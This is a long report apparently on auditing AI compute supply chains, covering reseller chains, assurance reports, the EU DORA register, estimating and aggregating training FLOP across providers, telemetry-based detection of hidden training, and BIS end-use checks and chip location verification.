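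The power test depends on the operator metering each rack or server, because an extra 570 kilowatts could go unnoticed in the total for a large building. Matching serial numbers to users also becomes harder when customers share machines or workloads move between connected sites, as Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes. A rack inspection in June can't show who used a server in March unless the operator kept a record of each assignment.

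Matching records can still hide a problem. Marlow and Fenwick could agree on false invoices, so two matching invoices are weaker evidence than one invoice that matches a bank statement. Quantity tests would also have missed Brightquay, the empty reseller in Osaka, because it rented 1,000 chips and passed on exactly 1,000. Reconciliation is therefore poor at detecting a company that appears in the records but does nothing, though it is good at finding one that is missing from them.

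### What a clean assurance report can leave out

Resellers and operators often answer an auditor's questions with an assurance report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls. SOC 2 is an American format that covers security and related subjects. ISAE 3402 is an international standard for reports on controls that affect customers' financial reporting. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a type 2 report also covers tests of whether they worked over a period.

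If the service company depends on a subcontractor, its report can treat that subcontractor in one of two ways. Under the inclusive method, the accountant also tests the subcontractor's controls. The subcontractor's managers must then sign their own statements about those controls, according to Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*. Under the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor and describes its work but excludes its controls, as the auditing website Ciferi explains for ISAE 3402. Schneider Downs considers a carve-out suitable when, for example, the subcontractor has its own report covering the same services.

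Suppose Fenwick provides a clean SOC 2 report that carves out Marlow and the operator. The accountant may have checked carefully how Fenwick's staff reset passwords and store customer files, but nobody checked for that report whether Fenwick's chips exist or who logs in to them. The opinion is correct, but it doesn't cover the links that matter to a compute audit.

An inclusive report would help an auditor follow the machines but probably not find the hidden user. Both methods deal with the companies that help provide a service, not with the customers who use it. Marlow's report could include the operator, but neither method would normally add Fenwick, which is Marlow's customer. An auditor could collect clean, inclusive reports on the operator and Marlow without learning anything about the 800 chips.

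A report may also be based on the assumption that customers apply some controls themselves. For the operator's report, one such control might be that every reseller checks who its own customers are. If Fenwick never checks, the operator's controls still work as described and the operator still gets a clean report. An auditor should look for these assumptions, the list of carved-out companies and the dates before reading the opinion.

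### What ISA 402 requires

Financial auditors have rules for relying on assurance reports about outside services. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018), the British edition of an international auditing standard, applies when the audited company uses an outside service that affects its accounts. If the company's own records don't explain the service well enough, the auditor can obtain an assurance report, ask the service company for specific information, visit it, or send another auditor.

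An auditor who uses an assurance report must be satisfied that its author is competent and independent and worked to adequate standards. The report must cover a suitable date or period. The auditor must also check whether the client applies the controls that the report assumes. A type 1 report can't show that controls worked, so an auditor who wants to rely on them needs a type 2 report or new tests. For a type 2 report, the auditor considers the length of the period tested, how long ago it ended and whether the tests are relevant to the question.

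If an assurance report carves out a subcontractor whose services are relevant, the auditor must still apply the same requirements to that subcontractor. An auditor who can't get enough evidence must modify the audit opinion. The auditor also can't shift responsibility to the accountant who wrote the assurance report.

Like ISA 550, ISA 402 covers only audits of accounts, but its rule on missing evidence is also useful for compute audits. Under that rule, an auditor who couldn't trace Fenwick's 800 chips would have to qualify the conclusion, instead of issuing a clean result for the other 1,200 with a short note about scope.

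### The EU's register of technology providers

DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology (ICT). This register is the most developed working model for mapping such chains. The annex to the regulation on the register, reproduced by Springlex (2024), has one template for the providers and their ultimate parents and another that links the companies in each supply chain. Firms rank each company by how close its contract is to the firm, according to Springlex's *Ranking of ICT third-party providers in the supply chain* (2024). A direct provider has rank 1, and its subcontractor has rank 2.

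If the animation studio kept such a register, Fenwick would be rank 1, Marlow 2, the operator 3 and the leasing company 4. The ranks make some gaps easy to find. A chain with companies at ranks 1 and 3 but none at rank 2 is missing a link, and a computer can search for that without understanding the contracts. A firm also can't use an internal contract to hide an outside supplier, because when a group company buys a service from outside for the firm, the register must show both contracts, according to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

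Under the templates in the *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024), drafted by the three EU supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities, firms report the supply chain only for services that support critical or important functions. This keeps the burden proportionate. A similar rule for compute could require full chains only above a certain amount of capacity. It would then need to add up each user's contracts, or a large user could stay below the threshold by splitting its capacity across several chains.

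The first registers were of poor quality. After test submissions, the ESAs (2025) reported data problems that often required national authorities to ask firms for corrected files. ACPR's *Résilience opérationnelle numérique* (2025), a presentation by France's banking and insurance supervisor, reports that 84 percent of firms filed a register but that the European authorities could process only 39 percent of those, or registers from about one French firm in three. The supervisor blamed a tight schedule, validation rules that changed during the filing period, an unfamiliar format and firms that had underestimated the work.

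*DORA-update 7* (2026), from the Dutch financial markets supervisor AFM, reports that the European Banking Authority accepted 40 percent of registers from AFM-supervised firms in 2025 and 94 percent in 2026. Firms understood the task better by then, and many had hired outside help. They could also correct and resubmit a file as often as needed.

These percentages mostly measure whether the files passed technical checks, and they are a poor guide to whether the reported chains are accurate. AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), from an association of European financial-market firms, says that many common errors came from minor technical details such as capitalization. The checks can therefore reject a register that names every subcontractor and miss an omitted subcontractor if the remaining ranks look complete.

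The first registers were imperfect, but the ESAs still used the data, collected in April and May 2025, to identify 19 critical providers that November, according to Banco de España's *Supervision of critical ICT third-party providers*. Mistakes in some registers hardly matter for a large cloud company because it appears in so many, but a nominal reseller may appear in only one, so a single omission can hide it.

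DORA also traces the chain in the opposite direction from an export-control audit. A bank has its own reasons to keep an accurate register of its suppliers, because it wants to know what could interrupt its service. An operator checking remote access has to trace the chain down to its users, and a user who wants to stay hidden will not help. DORA's structure would suit a developer reporting where all its compute comes from. For hidden users, the register would have to start with the operator, and someone would have to check it against meters and payments.

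### What proposals for auditing AI developers cover

Proposals for auditing AI developers concentrate on the developer and its models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare ways for a developer to staff an audit function that reports directly to its board, using employees, an outside firm or both. The auditors could examine the models, the systems around them and the company's governance. Audits of the systems would cover "secure compute," access controls, logging and protection of the model's weights. Gomez and colleagues rate these audits as medium in cost and in disruption to releases, and note that conventional IT audit skills transfer well to them.

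This covers whether the compute is secure, not who supplies it or whether the supplier has any real function. The scheme has no separate level for resellers or hardware owners. An internal auditor could fill part of the gap by comparing the developer's training logs with its cloud invoices and payments, which would catch a training run on machines the developer has no contract for. To audit companies beyond the reseller, the auditor would need audit rights that the developer had negotiated in advance.

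External assurance has a similar focus. Gomez and colleagues describe outside evaluations in which METR tests models for dangerous capabilities, Apollo Research tests them for deception and Irregular tests them for cyberattack skills. Developers also publish security certifications, including SOC 2, and the carve-out question applies to these too if a cloud company owns the machines. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing assurance covers company-wide controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

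In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed spot checks of compute providers, which would start at the opposite end of the chain from the developer. The provider's auditor would see the meters and the invoice to the first reseller, but a developer's auditor sees only the logs and the invoice from the last one. Neither sees the contracts between resellers in the middle unless the audit rights extend that far or the two auditors are allowed to compare findings.

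### Are these audits too costly and intrusive?

Financial firms' experience with DORA supports the objection about cost. AFME's members consistently named the register as one of the hardest parts of the law, with many data fields and long exchanges with suppliers. Suppliers outside the EU could not use the EU's own company identifier, so they needed a legal entity identifier, a standard company code that they had no general duty to obtain. AFME wants authorities to treat a missing code as a data problem that firms can fix over time rather than as grounds for rejection. That is reasonable for a bank's printer supplier, but the auditor of a compute chain is looking for, among other things, resellers that can't or won't identify themselves, so the grace period there should be short.

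Choosing links by risk considerably reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose a chain has 40 contracts, one of them with a nominal intermediary, and the auditor can test only ten. A random selection has a 25 percent chance of including that contract. Now suppose eight contracts look risky, and the nominal one has a 70 percent chance of being among them. Testing all eight, plus two of the other 32 at random, raises the chance of including it to 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/32, or about 72 percent. The benefit depends entirely on how well the auditor judges risk. If that judgment is no better than chance, the method has no advantage, and the auditor would eventually learn this from the random tests.

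Who pays for the audit also matters, because a fixed cost, like a minimum number of employees, burdens a small reseller far more than a well-funded hidden user. A $50,000 audit would add 0.3 percent to Fenwick's yearly bill of about $17.3 million, but it would take a seventh of what a reseller with a 2 percent margin earns on that contract. Charging the operator or the final customer would avoid much of this burden. Several operators that use the same reseller could also share one audit.

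Access may be a harder problem than cost. AMAFI, a French association of financial-market firms, reports that on-site audits require shared spaces and computer systems to be separated, often to protect other people's personal data. A data center with hundreds of customers has the same problem. The auditor can reduce it by requesting records only for selected serial numbers and dates, and watching the operator's staff extract them. This protects the other customers, but the auditor sees only what the request covers. If Fenwick's hidden user had moved to servers outside the sample, the records would show no sign of that user. The auditor therefore still needs the building's total server count and power use to judge how much the sample leaves out.

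## Can computing split between several providers be measured and added up?

An auditor can usually estimate the computing done at each provider to within a factor of two and then add the estimates. It is much harder to establish that the jobs helped produce the same model for the same developer, because providers' ordinary records are fairly good evidence of a job's size but contain little about its purpose.

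### Two estimates of one training run

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilization rate (the share of peak speed they average) and the time in seconds. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and the developer achieves 40 percent of that.

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

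If the number of chips changes during the run, the auditor calculates each period separately and adds the results.

The other method estimates computing from the model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and the number of training tokens (the small pieces of text the model learns from). Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20.7 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.07 × 10^13), or again about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

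The shortcut is fairly accurate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, applied it to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 6 percent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed calculation.

The two methods are a useful check on each other because one uses the cloud operator's records of chips and hours, and the other uses the developer's records of parameters and tokens. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

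Utilization is usually the least certain number. Language-model training typically runs at 20 to 60 percent of peak speed, and that range makes a large difference in the example.

| Utilization | One run | Two such runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 3.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 40 percent | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.24 × 10^26 |
| 60 percent | 9.3 × 10^25 | 1.87 × 10^26 |
| 100 percent (ceiling) | 1.56 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

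Rental records show only the most computing the rented chips could have done, so they can't prove that even one of these runs stayed below 10^26. The auditor also needs a measure of the work done, such as the developer's log of tokens processed per second. The "utilization" reported by a chip's own monitoring is a poor substitute because it often means the share of time the chip was busy, which can be close to 100 percent even when the chip is calculating at well under half its peak speed.

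Peak speed also depends on how many bits each number uses. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A training FLOP total counts every operation equally, unlike TPP, which multiplies by the number of bits. An auditor who used the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run, with the same utilization rate, would therefore report about half the true total.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let a developer use either method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. For the two runs at 40 percent utilization, that margin gives a range from 8.7 × 10^25 to 1.62 × 10^26. An honest estimate could therefore fall on either side of 10^26, so an audit report should give both the range and the best estimate.

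Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gave 8.5 × 10^25 and the other 1.19 × 10^26, the result would be about 1.01 × 10^26. This is a reasonable way to get one number for a legal test, but the auditor should keep both estimates because a large gap may be a sign of missing work. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That seems far too lenient near a threshold, because a developer that reported half its computing would easily stay within the tenfold limit. Energy records can provide a third estimate if the first two disagree.

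The hardware method also gives an estimate of the computing done by Fenwick's hidden user, who seemed to be keeping 95 servers, or 760 chips, busy. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would perform about 7.9 × 10^23 operations in 30 days. At that rate, the user would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The calculation doesn't show whether the chips were training anything.

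### When may two runs be added?

Suppose the developer does one of the 6.2 × 10^25 runs at each of two providers. Each run alone exceeds the EU's lower threshold, but the runs must be added together to exceed the 10^26 threshold that California, New York and South Korea use. Whether the total matters legally depends on how the runs are related.

| Relationship between the runs | Add them? | Evidence |
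|---|---|---|
| The second continues training the model from the first | Yes | Saved weights, file transfers, training logs |
| Both train copies of one model and exchange updates | Yes | Network traffic, shared settings |
| They train two models that the developer later merges | Usually, but count any shared starting model once | Records of each model's origin |
| The second generates private training data for the first | Yes, under the EU guidelines | Data records, file transfers |
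| The second replaces a failed first run | Only the part that the final model kept | The saved copy from which training restarted |
| They train two models that stay separate | No | Separate weights and releases |

The auditor must also know that both runs belong to the same developer or to someone working on its behalf, which may require tracing who owns both accounts. Common ownership is not enough to justify adding the runs together, because a group that trains a language model at one provider and a weather model at another has a separate total for each model.

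Resellers create the opposite risk of counting the same work more than once. If Marlow, Fenwick and the operator each reported the 1,000 chips in the earlier chain, adding their reports would triple the true amount. The auditor can avoid this by matching serial numbers and dates and counting each chip-hour once.

Compute for merged models can also be miscounted. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then has two providers each train a specialized version with another 2.5 × 10^25, so each version's total is 8.5 × 10^25. If the developer merges the two versions, Erben and colleagues would count the base once and add both providers' training, which makes 1.1 × 10^26. Adding the versions' full totals would count the base twice and give 1.7 × 10^26.

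They recommend a different rule for a model assembled from existing ones as a "mixture of experts", in which different parts handle different inputs. For ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they would use the largest single figure, 10^25, instead of the sum, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new capabilities. They concede that this rule could let a developer hide computing. The European Commission includes the computing behind existing weights that a developer integrates, which suggests a total of 10^26. The sum is the better starting point for an audit of split computing, because if only the largest part counted, the total would fall as the work was split into more parts.

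Using several sites is not suspicious in itself, because the largest training runs need well over 100 megawatts of power and one location may not be able to supply it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers and that Google did the same for Gemini 1.5.

### Which development work should count?

A cloud bill usually covers more computing than a legal count does, because it includes everything a developer did with the chips, including failed experiments and tests of finished models. The table compares the Commission's guidelines, the proposal by Erben and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, which gives the view of an industry group of large AI developers.

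| Work | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned versions and failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded if people only learned from them | Excluded |
| Generating training data with a model | No specific rule | Included unless the data are public | Included only if the data depend on the model in training |
| Training a "teacher" whose answers another model learns from | No specific rule | Excluded | Excluded if the teacher is finished, but producing its answers counts |
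| Separately trained models, later combined | All included if trained further together | Included | Depends on the type of combination |
| Tolerance | Simplifications that change the total by less than 5 percent | 30 percent error | No detailed tracking of items that together use less than 20 percent |

The Forum and the Commission also leave out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory. Repeating them adds computation without improving the model.

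Developers benefit from a narrow count, so the Forum's list deserves some skepticism. But the Commission and the independent researchers also exclude abandoned versions, so the exclusion is not just an industry preference. The usual justification is that nothing from these versions enters the final model except what the staff learned. Counting every experiment would also penalize developers for testing ideas carefully.

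The exclusion for abandoned experiments and testing is hard to audit. Suppose the two cloud contracts add up to 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer attributes 15 percent to abandoned experiments and 8 percent to testing. The remaining 77 percent is about 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The auditor should ask for a list of runs that accounts for all the rented hours and identifies the saved copy of the model each run started from. If the final model was built from a copy saved during an "abandoned" run, the computing used to produce that copy belongs in the total.

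The most important disagreement is about whether to count the computing used to generate training data. When a developer generates 100 private samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission counts the computing for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. Erben and colleagues would usually exclude the computing used to generate data that another developer could reuse, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

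AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A count limited to the learning step would have left out more than 99 percent of the work. Erben and colleagues would include the computing used to choose moves, because the moves depended on the program's state at the time.

Training compute was easier to measure when nearly all of it went into one large initial run. That run accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now do much more after the initial run, including generating data and training models to reason. Data generation can appear on a different provider's bill from the main run, so an auditor who asks only for "training contracts" may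 miss it.

### Searching providers' records for a split run

The auditor in these examples already knows about both contracts. A regulator looking for compute structuring has to find them first. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to do this from records that cloud providers mostly keep already. Their method depends on five assumptions:

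- Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the largest training jobs.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, operations and network traffic without seeing the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify their customers' identities.
- Providers report large jobs, and an identifier for the customer, to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

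The records that Heim and colleagues found at compute providers support the second assumption. The assumption about the number of providers is weaker when a run is split, because a company that couldn't host the whole run may be able to host part of it. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 chips of the kind in the example perform 10^24 operations in 29 days, and many more than ten companies can supply 1,000 chips.

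The method first classifies each job. A job counts as training if the customer says it is. Otherwise, the method compares the job with limits for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of data transfer between servers.

| Result | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training | The customer declares it, or the job reaches all three limits |
| Potentially training | The job reaches one or two limits |
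| Non-training | The job reaches none |

For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 total operations at this stage, because each part of a split run may be much smaller than the whole. They deliberately favor false alarms over missed training runs. For example, a service that answers users' questions with 10,000 chips at 20 percent utilization would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, so the method would label it "potentially training" even though it trains nothing. As more companies run models for large numbers of users, investigating these false alarms will probably become more expensive.

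The method then adds up one customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another. It adds jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged a large amount of data, then combines both groups. If the total or the combined speed reaches a limit, the result is an inspection, not a finding that the customer broke a rule.

Suppose a customer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP at one provider from January to March and the same amount at another from April to June. A third provider runs a job of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at the same time as the second provider's job, and the two jobs exchange data heavily. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the data exchange, the method would not add the second and third jobs together, and no combination would reach 10^26 FLOP.

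However, the speed limit matters more than the total. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that training a frontier model below it would take at least three years. For 10^26 operations, that is about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 of the example's chips at 40 percent utilization. Exceeding that speed would be enough to trigger an inspection of any possible training job. Splitting a run into successive stages would therefore be much less useful, because each stage would still be fast. Many honest customers would also face inspections, so a first inspection would have to be cheap and limited.

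Adding successive jobs can also combine the computing used for unrelated models. The method doesn't check whether the second job started from the first one's weights, so a developer that trained a language model and then a weather model would get one total for both. An inspector would have to use the developer's logs to separate them.

Data exchange is better evidence of a connection. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte. Training it on 20.7 trillion tokens would take about 1.3 million updates if each update processed 16 million tokens. If two sites exchanged data equal to the size of the whole model after every update, they would transfer more than a million terabytes, which would be hard for a provider to overlook. Training methods that need less communication make this kind of detection less effective, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge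 that their detection method could fail if the exchange fell to almost zero.

Seferis and Fist's case for the method rests on assumptions. They reason that a customer can add other activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training requires. They did not test the method on a cloud company's records or measure how many split runs it would miss. "Likely feasible" is a fair description of this promising design, but an auditor can't quote an error rate for it.

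The method also assumes that the customer's identity is known. If one company rents from the first provider and an apparently unrelated company rents from the second, the method calculates two separate totals. A nominal intermediary can therefore keep the totals from being combined without changing the computing itself. Tracing the owners has to come first, and the providers then need a common identifier for the customer, even if they use a technique that adds totals without disclosing them.

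No provider can add up computing split between several providers on its own. Kryś and colleagues expect simultaneous jobs to be difficult to detect unless providers share information, and they consider progress on customer checks and workload monitoring too slow. Regulators also face considerable legal obstacles. About 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, and it is unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud providers' data. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary alternative in which developers ask their cloud providers for records to support their own reports. This would help an honest developer prove its total, but a developer could still leave out a provider by not asking it for records.

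### Can a provider recognize training?

Adding up possible training jobs across providers is useful only if each provider can recognize them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether software can do this from readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The software takes nine readings every second and never reads the customer's code, data or model.

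Training a model takes about three times as much computing per token as running it, because training also adjusts the model's parameters, which takes about twice as much calculation as producing an answer. The classifier looks for this physical signature and other patterns with 400 decision trees, each of which sorts a job by a series of yes-or-no tests. The trees' combined output is an estimated probability that the chip is being used for training.

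Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, 352 were runs of finished models and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and video rendering. Almost half the training runs were disguised. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy depended on how familiar the work was.

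| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All types of work together | 98.2 percent |
| A GPU model absent from the classifier's examples | At least 99 percent |
| An unfamiliar kind of disguise, on average | 95.2 percent |
| An unfamiliar disguise by someone who knew how the classifier worked | 43–87 percent |

Once the classifier had been trained on examples of a particular disguise, it detected that kind every time. This should help a provider that updates its software regularly, but the provider has to find each new disguise before it can supply examples. The last row is probably the best guide to what to expect from a determined, well-informed customer, although few customers would know the software that well.

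Disguised training was easier to recognize when it ran on several GPUs, with at least 99.6 percent accuracy, partly because communication between the chips left additional signs. That result matters most for large training runs, but the largest tests used only eight GPUs. All the experiments together took about 117 GPU-hours, compared with 43.2 million for the 90-day run in the example. The same signs may well be present in a cluster of 20,000 chips, but the experiments don't establish that the accuracy would be the same.

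As with tests for nominal intermediaries, alarms are less reliable when the target is rare, and training may be a small share of a provider's jobs. The classifier found 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. If those rates held for 1,000 jobs of which 50 were training, it would flag about 49 training jobs and 29 others, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the probability threshold for flagging a job, but it would then miss more training. A regulator looking for a hidden run might prefer a lower threshold.

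Even a correct alarm shows only that a chip was training. An hour of fine-tuning and an hour of a huge training run both count as training, so the auditor still needs to know the number of operations, the model and the customer before adding the job to a total.

The readings must also be trustworthy. A cloud customer controls its own software but not the provider's monitoring, so an honest provider can collect readings that the customer can't easily alter. But an operator that is itself under suspicion could send the regulator false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their conclusions conditional on hardware that protects the readings, a signed connection to whoever checks them, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. Until these protections exist, an auditor should get the readings directly from the operator, not a copy from a reseller, and compare them with power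 meters that neither company controls.

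## How do authorities check what companies report about chips and data centers?

Authorities check companies' reports about chips and data centers by inspecting sites, comparing imports with electricity use, demanding records and taking tips from employees. The US Congress is also close to requiring security checks on exported AI chips, which could include verifying their location. These methods are fairly good at establishing that chips exist and roughly where they are, but much weaker at showing who uses them, which is usually what a nominal intermediary obscures.

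### On-site end-use checks

BIS sends officials abroad to make end-use checks on exported goods. In a pre-license check, they examine whether the buyer is legitimate before the goods are shipped. In a post-shipment verification, they examine whether the goods are where they should be and whether the buyer uses them as declared.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), on exports to Russia and Belarus, describes how the bureau checks shipments. A specialist in the United States uses export records, license files and intelligence reports to select a shipment, then notifies the foreign government, the company or both. An officer visits the site, collects evidence and recommends one of three ratings. A supervisor makes the final decision.

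- *Favorable* means that the company is using the goods in line with the license and US rules.
- *Unfavorable* means that there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone to another user or place.
- *Unverified* means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused access or the officer couldn't find it.

The last rating is probably the most useful for identifying nominal intermediaries. In one case, a company listed in shipping records as being in Hong Kong did not answer the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, which BIS uses to warn exporters about companies it could not verify. Nobody at BIS followed up on the recommendation.

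The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers at US embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of them. Axios (2025) reported that there were 12 such officers in June 2025, which works out to about 135 checks each, or two to three a week. The total covers all products that BIS controls, so the number of checks on AI chips must be smaller.

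By July 2026, BIS had grown to 25 enforcement officials overseas and 299 enforcement positions in all. In *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress to fund 65 officials overseas and 669 positions in all, because the agency's officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. It is hard to judge whether 65 is the right number, because GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the staff it needs.

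### How much do these checks cover?

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS selected 642 of about 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a post-shipment verification between fiscal 2020 and 2024. That is about one in 14,600. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm products, are harmless. The objection is fair, but neither BIS nor the Inspector General gave the figure an auditor needs, which is the share of advanced-chip shipments that received a visit.

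The follow-up was also poor. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in the agency's case system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of this only from the audit. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed 157 files from the Russia and Belarus checks and found that 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these, but they could not find even the officer's report for seven.

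When a reseller mentions a favorable check, an auditor should ask for its date, the serial numbers the officer saw and whether the officer asked about remote users. If BIS declines to share these details, the check is only weak evidence about the reseller.

The inspector general also recommended that BIS calculate how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying a numerical target would push staff to rush. Quotas do carry that risk, but BIS already sets yearly targets for the checks. It could at least base those targets on an estimate of how many visits are needed to detect a given level of diversion.

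### What can a single visit miss?

An inspector visiting a data center can mistake fake servers for real ones. In a chip-smuggling indictment, the Justice Department alleges that the defendants showed a server maker's compliance team thousands of non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, prosecutors also allege that the defendants prepared replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. The allegations suggest that an officer should not rely on a server's label. It is safer to have the operator switch on the server, then read the identity stored in its hardware and compare it with the manufacturer's list.

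Officers can rarely test every machine this way, so what they find depends on the sample. Suppose a site reports 1,000 servers and 100 of them are missing or fake. An officer who tests 20 at random has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one problem. If only 10 are missing or fake, the chance falls to about 18 percent. A small random sample will therefore probably expose a warehouse full of replicas but miss the loss of one rack. Both figures assume random selection, so they don't apply if the company chooses the 20 servers.

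Advance notice causes a similar problem, because a company can prepare for a visit it knows about. The US government can't simply stop giving notice, because its officers usually need the host country's cooperation. But it could announce the visit and withhold the list of servers until the officer arrives.

Even a perfect count of the servers in a data center doesn't show who uses them remotely. If a company in Shanghai were using all 1,000 servers at a site, an officer who counted them would learn this only by asking for rental contracts and access records.

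BIS can also begin with a supplier's records, as it did in the Megaspeed inquiry when it requested Nvidia's. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the request covered both direct and indirect sales, so the authorities may examine a reseller's purchases before contacting the reseller.

### How does chip location verification work?

Delay-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the round-trip time limits how far that chip can be from the landmark.

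Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 2 milliseconds traveling each way, so the chip is within 600 kilometers. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Hong Kong, provided its key has never left the hardware.

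A slow reply narrows down the chip's location much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be as far as 4,500 kilometers away, or just across the border in Malaysia on a slow connection. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, but not to a single building. Moving a chip 20 kilometers changes the round trip by only about 0.13 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can hide. The method can therefore distinguish Malaysia from China but may not distinguish two data centers in the same city.

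Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a software-based system with several dozen landmarks would cost under $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has secure hardware that could sign the replies. Ansari rates the software version as achievable in the near term, while a tamper-resistant hardware version would need more research.

**Location checks don't show who rents a chip.** If every chip in a Malaysian data center replies from Malaysia, a regulator has good evidence that the chips haven't been smuggled elsewhere. But Chinese companies can also use American chips by renting access remotely, and a reseller that only rents out computing time would pass every location test.

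### Would US law require tracking?

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, would require exporters to secure advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism." Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a congressional press release, reports that the bill would require location verification. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that it would not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off switch.

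The difference comes largely from the committee's text, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under that text, periodic on-site audits and technical measures, such as signals from the chip, both count as security mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose between them. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. This is a good objection, especially if Commerce turns out to prefer inspections.

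The bill is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

Nvidia has developed optional monitoring software that data-center operators can install to track the condition and location of their chips. The company opposes mandatory controls in the chips themselves. In an August 2025 blog post, it argued that built-in kill switches and backdoors would give hackers a way into its customers' systems. This argument is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a location check, because a chip can respond to a timed query without accepting outside commands.

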